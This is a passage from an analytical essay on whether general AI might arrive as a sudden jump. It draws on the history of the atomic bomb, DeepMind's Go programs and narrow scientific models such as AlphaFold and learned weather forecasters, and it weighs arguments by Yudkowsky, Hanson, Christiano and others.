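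The project still had to produce enough uranium-235 and plutonium, and building factories and producing these materials took about 90% of its budget. World Economic Forum's *How today's nuclear weapons compare to those used in WWII* (2020) describes the two methods for bringing a critical mass together fast enough: firing one piece of uranium into another and crushing a hollow sphere of plutonium with ordinary explosives. *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people wrongly attribute the suddenness of nuclear weapons to physics alone, when scaling up production was also part of the progress. One reply objects that the time window and measure in this argument were chosen to fit a story. I think both are partly right. Thousands of people worked visibly for years, but none of the intermediate products was a weak bomb that an army could use.

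The damage from the first bombs was less unusual than their power. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry into the air war, compared the bombs with ordinary raids in a report reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. According to the report, the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 4.7 square miles and killed 70,000 to 80,000 people. In March 1945, 279 planes had destroyed 15.8 square miles of Tokyo with firebombs and killed about 84,000. The Nagasaki bomb destroyed 1.8 square miles, the same as the average of 93 raids on Japanese cities, though it killed about twenty times as many people as the average raid.

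One reason is that a single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on the area nearest to it. At Nagasaki, brick buildings suffered structural damage out to about 6,000 feet. The survey estimated that a 10-ton bomb would do the same damage out to 400 feet. The Nagasaki bomb therefore released about 2,000 times the energy but damaged only 225 times the area.

The atomic bomb mainly changed how much damage one plane could do. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that doing the same damage at Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 210 bombers carrying 2,100 tons. But the United States had built only about nine atomic bombs by the end of its 1946 tests. At 2,100 tons each, they equalled about 19,000 tons of ordinary bombs. According to the survey, American bombers dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July 1945 alone. At that rate, more than a year of atomic production equalled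 about two weeks of ordinary bombing. This comparison leaves out the effect on governments, which was immediate. Japan surrendered within a week of Nagasaki, though historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed.

The first nuclear bombs may not have been cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946, in 2014 dollars, an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 counting the whole project. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price is from 1920 and leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb. In a 2013 plan for new American weapons, the cost of nuclear explosive power was down to about $400 a ton, so the large drop in cost came well after the large gain in power.

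### Eleven arguments about general AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also reviews eleven reasons to expect a jump around the arrival of general AI. It finds none of them convincing, but calls the question open. The review assumes that jumps are extremely rare, because AI Impacts had verified only about five at the time. The later investigation found 15 events that caused clear jumps of more than ten years, so the review's base rate is probably too low.

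Two of the arguments come from human evolution and brain size. AI Impacts repeats Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't selecting for what humans are good at, and adds that if extra hardware brings such large gains, developers will already be using a lot of it. It considers the two arguments weak but thinks more research could strengthen them. A third argument is the intelligence explosion. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very few run fast and far enough to dominate the world. It would change its view if someone produced a good quantitative model in which the intelligence explosion does.

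Two more arguments concern the huge number of copies of the first general AI that developers could run. But most software is just as easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, where it replaces one that was slightly worse. Copying can therefore make an existing jump larger, but AI Impacts doesn't see how it could create one. This seems right to me, so Bensinger's point about running many copies adds little unless the first AGI is already much better than earlier systems.

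The review also covers Bensinger's step from zero to one, under the name "starting high". AI Impacts leaves such steps out of its measurements because every invention involves one. The first roller coaster, for example, raised "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero. AI Impacts argues that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader, older measure, and that such jumps are rare. An AGI that transformed the economy would raise the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for centuries. Nuclear weapons show that the first version of a technology can cause a jump in a very old measure, in their case explosive power per kilogram, though they caused no such jump in cost-effectiveness.

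Three arguments involve thresholds in usefulness rather than in the technology:

- A self-driving car that is safe enough to replace a driver may already be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars arrive. AI Impacts replies that people can usually adopt part of a technology early, as drivers did with navigation. It admits that this doesn't always work, because a driver can't borrow a computer's reaction speed.
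- A small technical gain might make a product far more valuable. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach it, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. The bomb's poor value for money in 1946 fits this reasoning.
- AI might become much more valuable as soon as it can outcompete people. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill and jobs contain many tasks, so AI wouldn't overtake everyone at once.

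The review gives no real verdict on AlphaZero because AI Impacts hadn't checked whether it was a jump. The remaining argument is the single-target claim, that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts calls this argument weak because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence were unusually simple and very simple inventions did tend to cause jumps. The bomb is only slight evidence for the second condition because, although Szilard's idea can be explained in a sentence, turning it into a weapon took twelve years and a wartime industry.

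### Whether reasoning has a critical mass

General reasoning would resemble the bomb if its improvement could sustain itself past some threshold and if a wide gap separated it from everything earlier. Such a threshold is plausible. In the geometric series for insights, the total has no limit once each insight leads to at least one more, and a chain reaction follows the same arithmetic.

But crossing such a point doesn't determine how fast growth will be afterwards. Suppose AI does research in rounds of three months, and each round is 10% more productive than the last. This process sustains itself, but its output takes about 22 months to double. If each round is twice as productive as the last, output doubles in three months. Reactors cross the same threshold as bombs, but operators can control them by keeping each fission causing almost exactly one more. Unlike neutrons, insights may also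 get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which could bring the process back below the threshold.

The gap is harder to argue for. Physicists worked out the energy of a single fission within weeks of the discovery, more than six years before the first bomb. Nobody can do a similar calculation for minds. Byrnes's simple core of intelligence would be the closest equivalent of nuclear energy, but his evidence for it comes from the brain, and he can't say how much better it would be than a language model with the same computing power. The wide range of human ability might suggest that there is no gap, since people range from those who struggle with fractions to Fields Medalists. Bensinger could reply that all these people share the same basic machinery and are already past the gap.

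The bomb is good evidence that a technology people badly want can cross a threshold sharply, although the wider record makes such crossings the exception. It supports the single-target claim only by showing that some inventions are like this, and reasoning may not be one of them. Whether it supports the no-precursor claim depends on what counts as a precursor. No army had a weaker fission bomb first, but armies had used chemical explosives for centuries, much as Byrnes expects people to be using language models when his new kind of AI arrives. The effect of the first few bombs also weakens the inference from a jump in ability to an equally large jump in practical effect. The bomb has almost no bearing on the joint-arrival claim, because it does only one job. Nuclear electricity and nuclear submarines relied on the same physics, but engineers needed most of another decade to develop them.

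## Go-playing programs

The history of Go programs is a closer comparison for AI than the bomb because it comes from AI research itself. It includes dated matches and a rating for each program. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagree about both what happened and what it means.

### How the programs worked

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined huge numbers of move sequences and scored the resulting positions with formulas that experts had refined. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, say this is hard to do in Go because of the number of possible sequences and the difficulty of judging a position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, says no scientist had found good rules of thumb for Go, and therefore treats learning from games as the only way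 forward.

DeepMind's AlphaGo looked ahead with a tree search that used two neural networks. DeepMind trained the first, a "policy network", on 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%. The policy network then improved by playing against itself, and the second network, a "value network", learned from such games to estimate who was winning (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016).

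In AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, one network does both jobs, and the search works as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is a move's average result so far, and *U* is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined, the network estimates the winner and gives each possible next move a probability.
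3. The program adds the new estimate to the average of every move on the path.
4. After about 1,600 repetitions, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

The bonus is *U* = *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried move A 33 times and move B 3 times. A has a probability of 0.8 and an average result of 0.50, while B has a probability of 0.2 and an average result of 0.40. Adding the bonus to the average gives A a score of about 0.64 and B a score of 0.70, so the program tries B next, even though B's average is lower.

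The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, so the program can train the network on the search's choices. After each batch of games, it adjusts the network to bring the network's probabilities closer to those choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

Each successor needed less from its designers. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games and started from random play. AlphaZero, published that December, stopped exploiting the Go board's symmetry and also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost the same settings. MuZero, from November 2019, replaced the rules in its search with a model of each game that it learned itself.

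### The matches and the ratings

Until 2015, Go programs played only at amateur level. In October of that year, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in the first win by a program over a professional in an even match. It beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In May 2017, a later version won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

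The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games and one with a 400-point lead has odds of about 10 to 1. The rating for Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, is approximate and comes from *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). The others come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues).

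| Program | Date of result | Elo rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | Amateur level |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) | October 2017 | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

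AlphaGo Lee trained for several months. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo Lee in eight hours. But AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games, and a single chip would have needed about four and a half years to do the same work.

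### A jump or a steady climb

The best rating among public Go programs rose by about 1,200 points when AlphaGo appeared. AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, so the result depends on how fast previous programs were improving. If they gained 50 points a year, the jump equals 24 years of progress. If they gained 150, it equals eight, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Expert opinion provides a rough alternative estimate. Silver and Hassabis noted in their 2016 announcement that experts had expected it to take at least ten more years for a program to beat an elite professional, which would put the jump right around the threshold.

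The ratings of DeepMind's own versions rose much more steadily. They gained 595 points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches and 1,119 in the next ten months, or about 119 points a month and then 112. Progress within a single training run was also smooth. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it understood the basics of territory. It learned some things in a strange order, though. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero only understood them much later.

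The public series is better for assessing the sharp-crossing claim, because the claim compares the crossing with the field's earlier progress, and DeepMind's series begins after most of the change in method had happened. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also calls AlphaGo a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go engines. Bensinger's essay for MIRI quotes a stronger description from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that programs went within a year from losing every match against the worst professionals to being unbeatable. This is slightly exaggerated, since Lee Sedol won a game five months after the Fan Hui match, and the 60–0 result came ten months after that. But fifteen months is still very short compared with the decades that programs spent at amateur level.

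### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

In his earlier debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had doubted that an AI's architecture, or basic design, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this view. The program used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. One laboratory had made it with a simple design, and without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo either, and that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

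DeepMind's experiments support him on architecture. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same set of games, replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. The newer type came from image recognition, so Go programs gained a lot from an advance made for another purpose. In another test, a network that learned from human games predicted professionals' moves better than a self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

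The speed of learning is weaker evidence. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 every second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program learned quickly largely because computers can play games of Go in very little time.

Yudkowsky expected this kind of objection and pointed out that humans also had the complete rules of Go, yet took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in days. Anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must therefore assume that the real world contains facts that an AI can't learn quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. This is fair, but the assumption can be quite modest, because even facts that are easy to understand are slow to learn if each one takes a week in a laboratory to discover.

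Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists or fit a line to data. Such tools can be superhuman at particular tasks, and Go happened to be a task that one of them could handle. But he thought most useful software needs complicated combinations of tools, whose details matter more than their architecture. He therefore considered AlphaGo Zero little evidence about a system that could do the work of a whole economy.

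Go probably suited image-recognition networks because, as Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero paper, these networks look for the same local patterns everywhere, and the rules of Go are also local and the same across the board. Chess fits less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only move forward. Yet AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the best shogi program after less than two. So the fit between Go and the network can't fully explain the program's success, although all three games have exact rules and a clear winner.

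One reader of the exchange, who also pictured the mind as a toolbox, said they would move towards Yudkowsky's view if they saw a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaZero and MuZero continued that pattern for two years, but only in games.

### How little had gone into Go

Christiano attributes the jump to a lack of earlier investment. Go was famous, but a stronger Go program wasn't worth much money, so few people had worked seriously on one. Crazy Stone was largely the work of one researcher, Rémi Coulom, whereas DeepMind's 2016 paper had 20 authors, and the program that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 graphics chips. When Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo, Christiano asked him whether neural networks that judge positions would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess-engine quality over time.

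AlphaZero's matches allow a rough test. In chess, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 Elo points. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses, a lead of about 400. In Go, even the first AlphaGo was about 1,200 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The lead was smallest in chess, where programmers had spent far more effort than in Go, as Christiano would expect. The chess figure is probably too small, because frequent draws between strong players compress the ratings, but it would have to be very wrong to change the order.

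This is good evidence that progress on neglected problems can jump. It is weaker evidence that progress on heavily funded problems can't, because the improvements in Go came partly from image recognition, where many more people were working. Someone tracking only the money spent on Go would have missed those improvements. The same could happen with AGI if it comes from Yudkowsky's "weird outskirt" of the industry.

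### Rules, simulations and scores

Bensinger's argument begins with the point that the real world, unlike a Go board, is too complex to simulate. AlphaGo Zero shows how much that difference matters. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, over 2,000 points below the full program and slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Most of its advantage over that version therefore depended on looking ahead, which it could do perfectly because the rules of Go determine exactly how each move changes the board.

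Go also has a clear score, though DeepMind had to adjust how it was counted. The usual human ways of counting territory aren't well defined if a game stops too early, so DeepMind trained its program with a scoring rule that always gives a result. In surgery, by contrast, doctors may wait months to learn whether an operation worked, and then disagree about whether it did.

MuZero removed the need for a perfect simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three parts that learn together. One turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move would change those numbers and what reward it would bring, and a third suggests moves and estimates the eventual outcome. The list only has to help predict rewards, outcomes and good moves, even if the board couldn't be redrawn from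 it, so MuZero learns which details it can ignore. This is a small version of the engineer's problem of choosing how to picture a steel beam, though MuZero solves it separately for each game.

In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, and its learned model worked as well as the real rules even in searches about a hundred times longer than those in training. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, but longer searches helped only a little in Atari and stopped helping after about 100 simulated moves, probably because the learned model was less accurate there. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games with random events for later work, and their method didn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

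MuZero still needed an enormous amount of practice. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed, although the training took 12 hours. A version that used less data, 200 million frames or about 39 days of play, still reached a median score about seven times that of human testers. Even 39 days of trial and error would be unacceptable for a robot surgeon learning on patients. MuZero also received the score from the game and a list of legal moves in each real position. So it replaced the handwritten rules, but it still relied on a clear measure of success and many trials in which mistakes did no harm.

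Go therefore supports the sharp-crossing claim for a single skill, under conditions that most real work doesn't meet. AlphaZero slightly supports the joint-arrival claim, since one design learned three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. The single-target claim also gets slight support, because general methods replaced many handmade parts, though none of these games required reasoning about the physical world. Go isn't evidence for or against the no-precursor claim, because neither AlphaGo nor the weaker programs that existed for decades before it did work that an economy depends on.

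## Narrow models of proteins, weather and cells

People rely on programs that predict protein shapes or next week's weather, so these programs can test the no-precursor claim in a way that Go programs couldn't. They also predict things that nobody can simulate exactly, which is the starting point of Bensinger's argument for general reasoning. If a narrow program predicts such things well, their complexity alone doesn't make general reasoning necessary.

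### Why folding is expensive to simulate

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes how Christian Anfinsen used a small enzyme in 1961 to show that the sequence of amino acids can determine the fold by itself. In principle, a computer could therefore work out the shape from the sequence and the laws of physics.

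Simulating a protein atom by atom takes too many steps to be practical. Chemical bonds vibrate about 10¹⁴ times a second, so a simulation has to advance by about a femtosecond at a time to follow them. But most natural processes last from microseconds to seconds, according to *Sampling of the conformational landscape of small proteins with Monte Carlo methods*. Simulating one microsecond takes about a billion steps, and at each step the program has to calculate the forces on thousands of atoms.

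In 1998, Duan and Kollman simulated one microsecond of the motion of a protein fragment only 36 amino acids long. *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process* reports that the simulation took two months of computing and was about a hundred times longer than the best of the period. The fragment still didn't fold completely, according to *When fast is better*. At that speed, simulating a full millisecond would have taken about 167 years.

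Anton, a supercomputer designed for this kind of work, later followed a small protein from a fully extended chain to its folded shape. But even a long simulation will be inaccurate if it describes the forces inaccurately. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) say this approach struggled even with moderate-sized proteins, partly because of inaccurate physics and the amount of computation required. John Jumper had spent three years at the company that built Anton. According to Rothman, he knew he would probably never have that much computing power again, and turned to machine learning methods that needed less.

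### Relatives instead of forces

AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that Jumper led, relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. Suppose that, across hundreds of species, position 87 in the chain has a small amino acid whenever position 12 has a bulky one, and vice versa. A biologist can then infer, without calculating any forces, that the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one would leave a gap or cause a collision.

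AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure as follows:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins.
2. A neural network fills in two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of positions in the chain. Over 48 rounds, it uses each table to correct the other.
3. A second part of the network places each amino acid in space as a separate rigid piece, and moves and turns the pieces until they form a structure.
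4. The program feeds the result back through the network several times and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

Jumper and colleagues built some geometry into the second step. If position A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network therefore updates the pairs in triangles, which makes it easier to find distances that could all be true of one object.

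The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that several generations of biologists have contributed to. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, and trained a new network on the high-confidence predictions together with the structures from the archive.

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein chain but doesn't reproduce the process of folding. Rothman compares it to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of planets before Newton explained them. AlphaFold relies on comparing related sequences, and its accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30. It is also much weaker for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

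### From the contest to the laboratory

Every two years, a contest called CASP gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved but not published, so nobody can do well by remembering the answers. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that groups typically have three weeks to send in predictions. Assessors then compare the predictions with the real structures.

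In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst 5% of each structure. That is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, call the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

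The first AlphaFold had won the previous contest, in 2018, with a median error of 6.6 ångströms. The proteins were different, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement over two years was clearly large, and it came from a new system rather than steady refinement of the first. Hassabis recalled that his team at DeepMind pushed the first system as far as they could, decided after about six months that it would never be accurate enough for biologists, and started again. For another six months to a year, the new system was worse than the old one.

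AlphaFold 2 was useful almost immediately. Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35% of human proteins had any entry in the Protein Data Bank, often for just a fragment. After the database search, AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids. DeepMind applied it to all human proteins, and Rothman wrote that every laboratory he knew was using it by 2023. Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

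Later systems, such as AlphaFold 3 in 2024, predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of DeepMind, announced a successor that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with unfamiliar molecules. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, reports that the successor is about 76% accurate at predicting the contact between antibodies and their targets, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3. Several openly available models now roughly match AlphaFold 3.

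These are the company's own results, and nobody has independently replicated them, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. It also reports that no person has yet received any of the company's drugs, though the first trial may begin by the end of 2026. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that neither version of AlphaFold had much affected the world outside the laboratory. That is still largely true of medicine, but most structural biologists use AlphaFold, so it is hard to dismiss it as a forerunner that changed nothing.

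### Weather forecasts without the equations

A conventional weather forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. It then applies the equations for wind, heat and moisture to each box, advancing a few minutes at a time. It has to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud.

GraphCast, a DeepMind model, instead learned how the weather tends to change from one state to the next. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained it on 39 years of past weather. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and repeats this step 40 times to reach ten days. It was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on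 about 90% of 1,380 measures. A forecast took less than a minute on one AI chip, whereas the conventional one needs a supercomputer.

In training, the network learned to make the average squared error as small as possible, which favours forecasts that fall between the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm has an even chance of bringing a town 20 millimetres of rain or missing it. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of either 0 or 400, which averages 200. A forecast of 10 always has a squared error of 100, so it scores better, even though neither outcome brings 10 millimetres. Over many days, this makes forecasts too smooth.

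GenCast, a later DeepMind model, avoids much of this by producing many forecasts, each a plausible course for the weather. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, found that GenCast beat ECMWF's set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. A single 15-day forecast took eight minutes on one chip.

ECMWF has since adopted the approach. In February 2025 it began running its own learned model, AIFS, as a regular service alongside its physics-based model, and that July it added a version that makes multiple forecasts. The accuracy gains ECMWF reported were modest, at up to 20% on some measures, but it also reported that each forecast used about a thousand times less energy.

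Learned models do worse on weather outside the range of their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and other learned models. The learned models tended to underestimate these extremes, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the previous record by more.

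Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and the model then failed to predict the strongest ones from what it had learned about weaker storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still predict them there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A physics-based model can do better because its equations also apply to winds that nobody has recorded.

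### Cells, where simple sums did as well

Biologists can switch a gene off, or make it more active, and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. They can't try every combination, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. Several groups have therefore trained large neural networks, some on data from tens of millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

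In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven such models with very simple methods. One test used data from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the results for the other half.

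The simple method added the two effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating gene A doubles the activity of some third gene, and activating gene B triples it, then activating both should multiply it by six. This method can't predict any interaction between A and B, but none of the seven models had a smaller error. For genes that weren't altered in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model or a guess that altering the new gene would have the average effect of altering the others.

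Other researchers have disputed what such comparisons measure. Altering one gene leaves most others nearly unchanged, so a method can score well by predicting almost no change. Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that many common measures can barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one. They found that the neural networks did better than simple guesses on measures that can tell the two apart.

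But a poor measure can also make a model look better than it is. Cells with an altered gene often differ from unaltered cells in the same general ways, whichever gene biologists altered, for instance because the cells are under stress. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) show in *Systema* that a model can score well by predicting these shared differences. Predicting the effects specific to altering a new gene was much harder. The networks may well have learned something real, but they have had no success comparable to AlphaFold's.

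### What the successes needed

Researchers building protein and weather models had large amounts of data in a standard form, a fixed question, and an error measure that nearly everyone accepted. Researchers working on cells also have a lot of data, but a gene's effect varies by cell type, and they still disagree about how to score an answer. Measuring a cell destroys it, so they can't observe the same cell before and after a change. They have to compare two groups of cells and separate the effect of the change from the ordinary variation between cells.

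People did much of the work of narrowing the problems that these models solved. Structural biologists spent decades collecting protein structures and agreeing on how to record them. GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather data from ECMWF, which had combined old observations with a physics-based model to fill in the gaps. Learned models replaced the part of forecasting that takes the most computation, but they generally still start from a conventional system's estimate of today's weather.

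The journalist Timothy Lee thinks this kind of dependence is a general obstacle. A reader had suggested to him that AI could master real-world problems by practising in a simulation of physics, much as AlphaZero mastered Go. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee replies that nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so programmers have to leave things out, and they must already know how rockets fail to know what they can safely omit. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who have never thought of this will leave it out of both the design and the simulator, and a program that practises in that simulator will learn to build rockets that work only in simulation.

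AlphaFold is a partial exception. Some proteins fold properly only around a haem group, the iron-containing part that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold can predict the shape of such a protein even when its input omits the haem. Its designers didn't have to decide whether they could ignore the haem, because the network learned from real structures what shape to expect. So a model can sometimes learn what to leave out, but only from records of what really happened. Those records existed for proteins, but there is no archive of 200,000 rocket launches, and an AI would have to build and launch the rockets to create one.

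This is a good argument against superhuman engineering by simulation alone. It is a weaker argument against general reasoning, since people don't have perfect simulators either. An engineer who has never heard of fuel slosh may still suspect it after watching someone carry a full bucket. A general reasoner would add that kind of connection, which the narrow models can't make.

### Whether complex systems allow good enough models

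The bioinformatician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Lee. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. An emulation needs a mathematical model that can predict what the system will do, and they hold that no such model is possible for complex systems such as the brain. They think this rules out even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. The 2025 edition keeps the same core argument.

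Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that present mathematics can't model such systems perfectly. To show that no future mathematics could, they would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They offer no such proof. He also argues that a perfect model isn't necessary, because people act on incomplete models all the time. A balloonist, for example, is better off without a description of every atom in the balloon.

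Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system (getting the same results from the same inputs) from emulating it (getting them in the same way). In these terms, AlphaFold simulates folding without emulating it. This suggests that anyone who claims intelligence can only be reproduced by emulation needs a separate argument, though it doesn't prove that intelligence can be simulated without emulation.

Weather is a useful test of the claim about complex systems, since Landgrebe and Smith count turbulence among the simplest examples. They argue that even an approximate model must fail because its errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees that doubles every two days. After ten days the error is 3.2 degrees, still good enough for many purposes. After 20 days it would be over 100 degrees, and the forecast would be worthless well before then. Exponential growth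 in errors limits how far ahead the model is useful, but doesn't make it useless. Forecasters also start again from new observations every day. A plumber does much the same by checking for leaks after tightening a joint, and a machine could too.

Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of this, because they are enthusiastic about narrow AI. They approvingly quote another critic, Erik Larson, who thinks success in protein folding brings general intelligence no closer. A reader can reject their proof of impossibility and still agree with Larson.

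### Two meanings of "precursor"

A precursor can be something useful that came earlier, as the horse-drawn carriage came before the aeroplane, or a step towards the later thing, as the glider was. If anyone ever builds AGI, AlphaFold and the weather models will clearly be precursors of it in the first sense.

The second sense has some support too. Hassabis has said that he worked on general AI throughout his career, and that DeepMind began the protein project roughly on the day his team came back from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. But the technical ideas mostly came from general methods, which made these narrow systems possible. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, a method of weighing which parts of the input bear on which others, that had first succeeded in language models. It also learns partly by filling in hidden amino acids, as some language models learn by filling in hidden words. GenCast starts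 from random noise and refines it into a forecast, a technique already used in image generators. There is much less evidence that the narrow systems have contributed to general reasoning.

The distinction matters because Drexler expects many bounded services to do valuable work, while Christiano expects slightly worse versions of AGI to appear before AGI. AlphaFold fits Drexler's description well, but it isn't a slightly worse AGI. It can't decide which protein is worth studying or detect that an experiment has gone wrong, and greater accuracy wouldn't change that. For the same reason, years of experience with AlphaFold would teach safety researchers little about controlling a system that makes plans.

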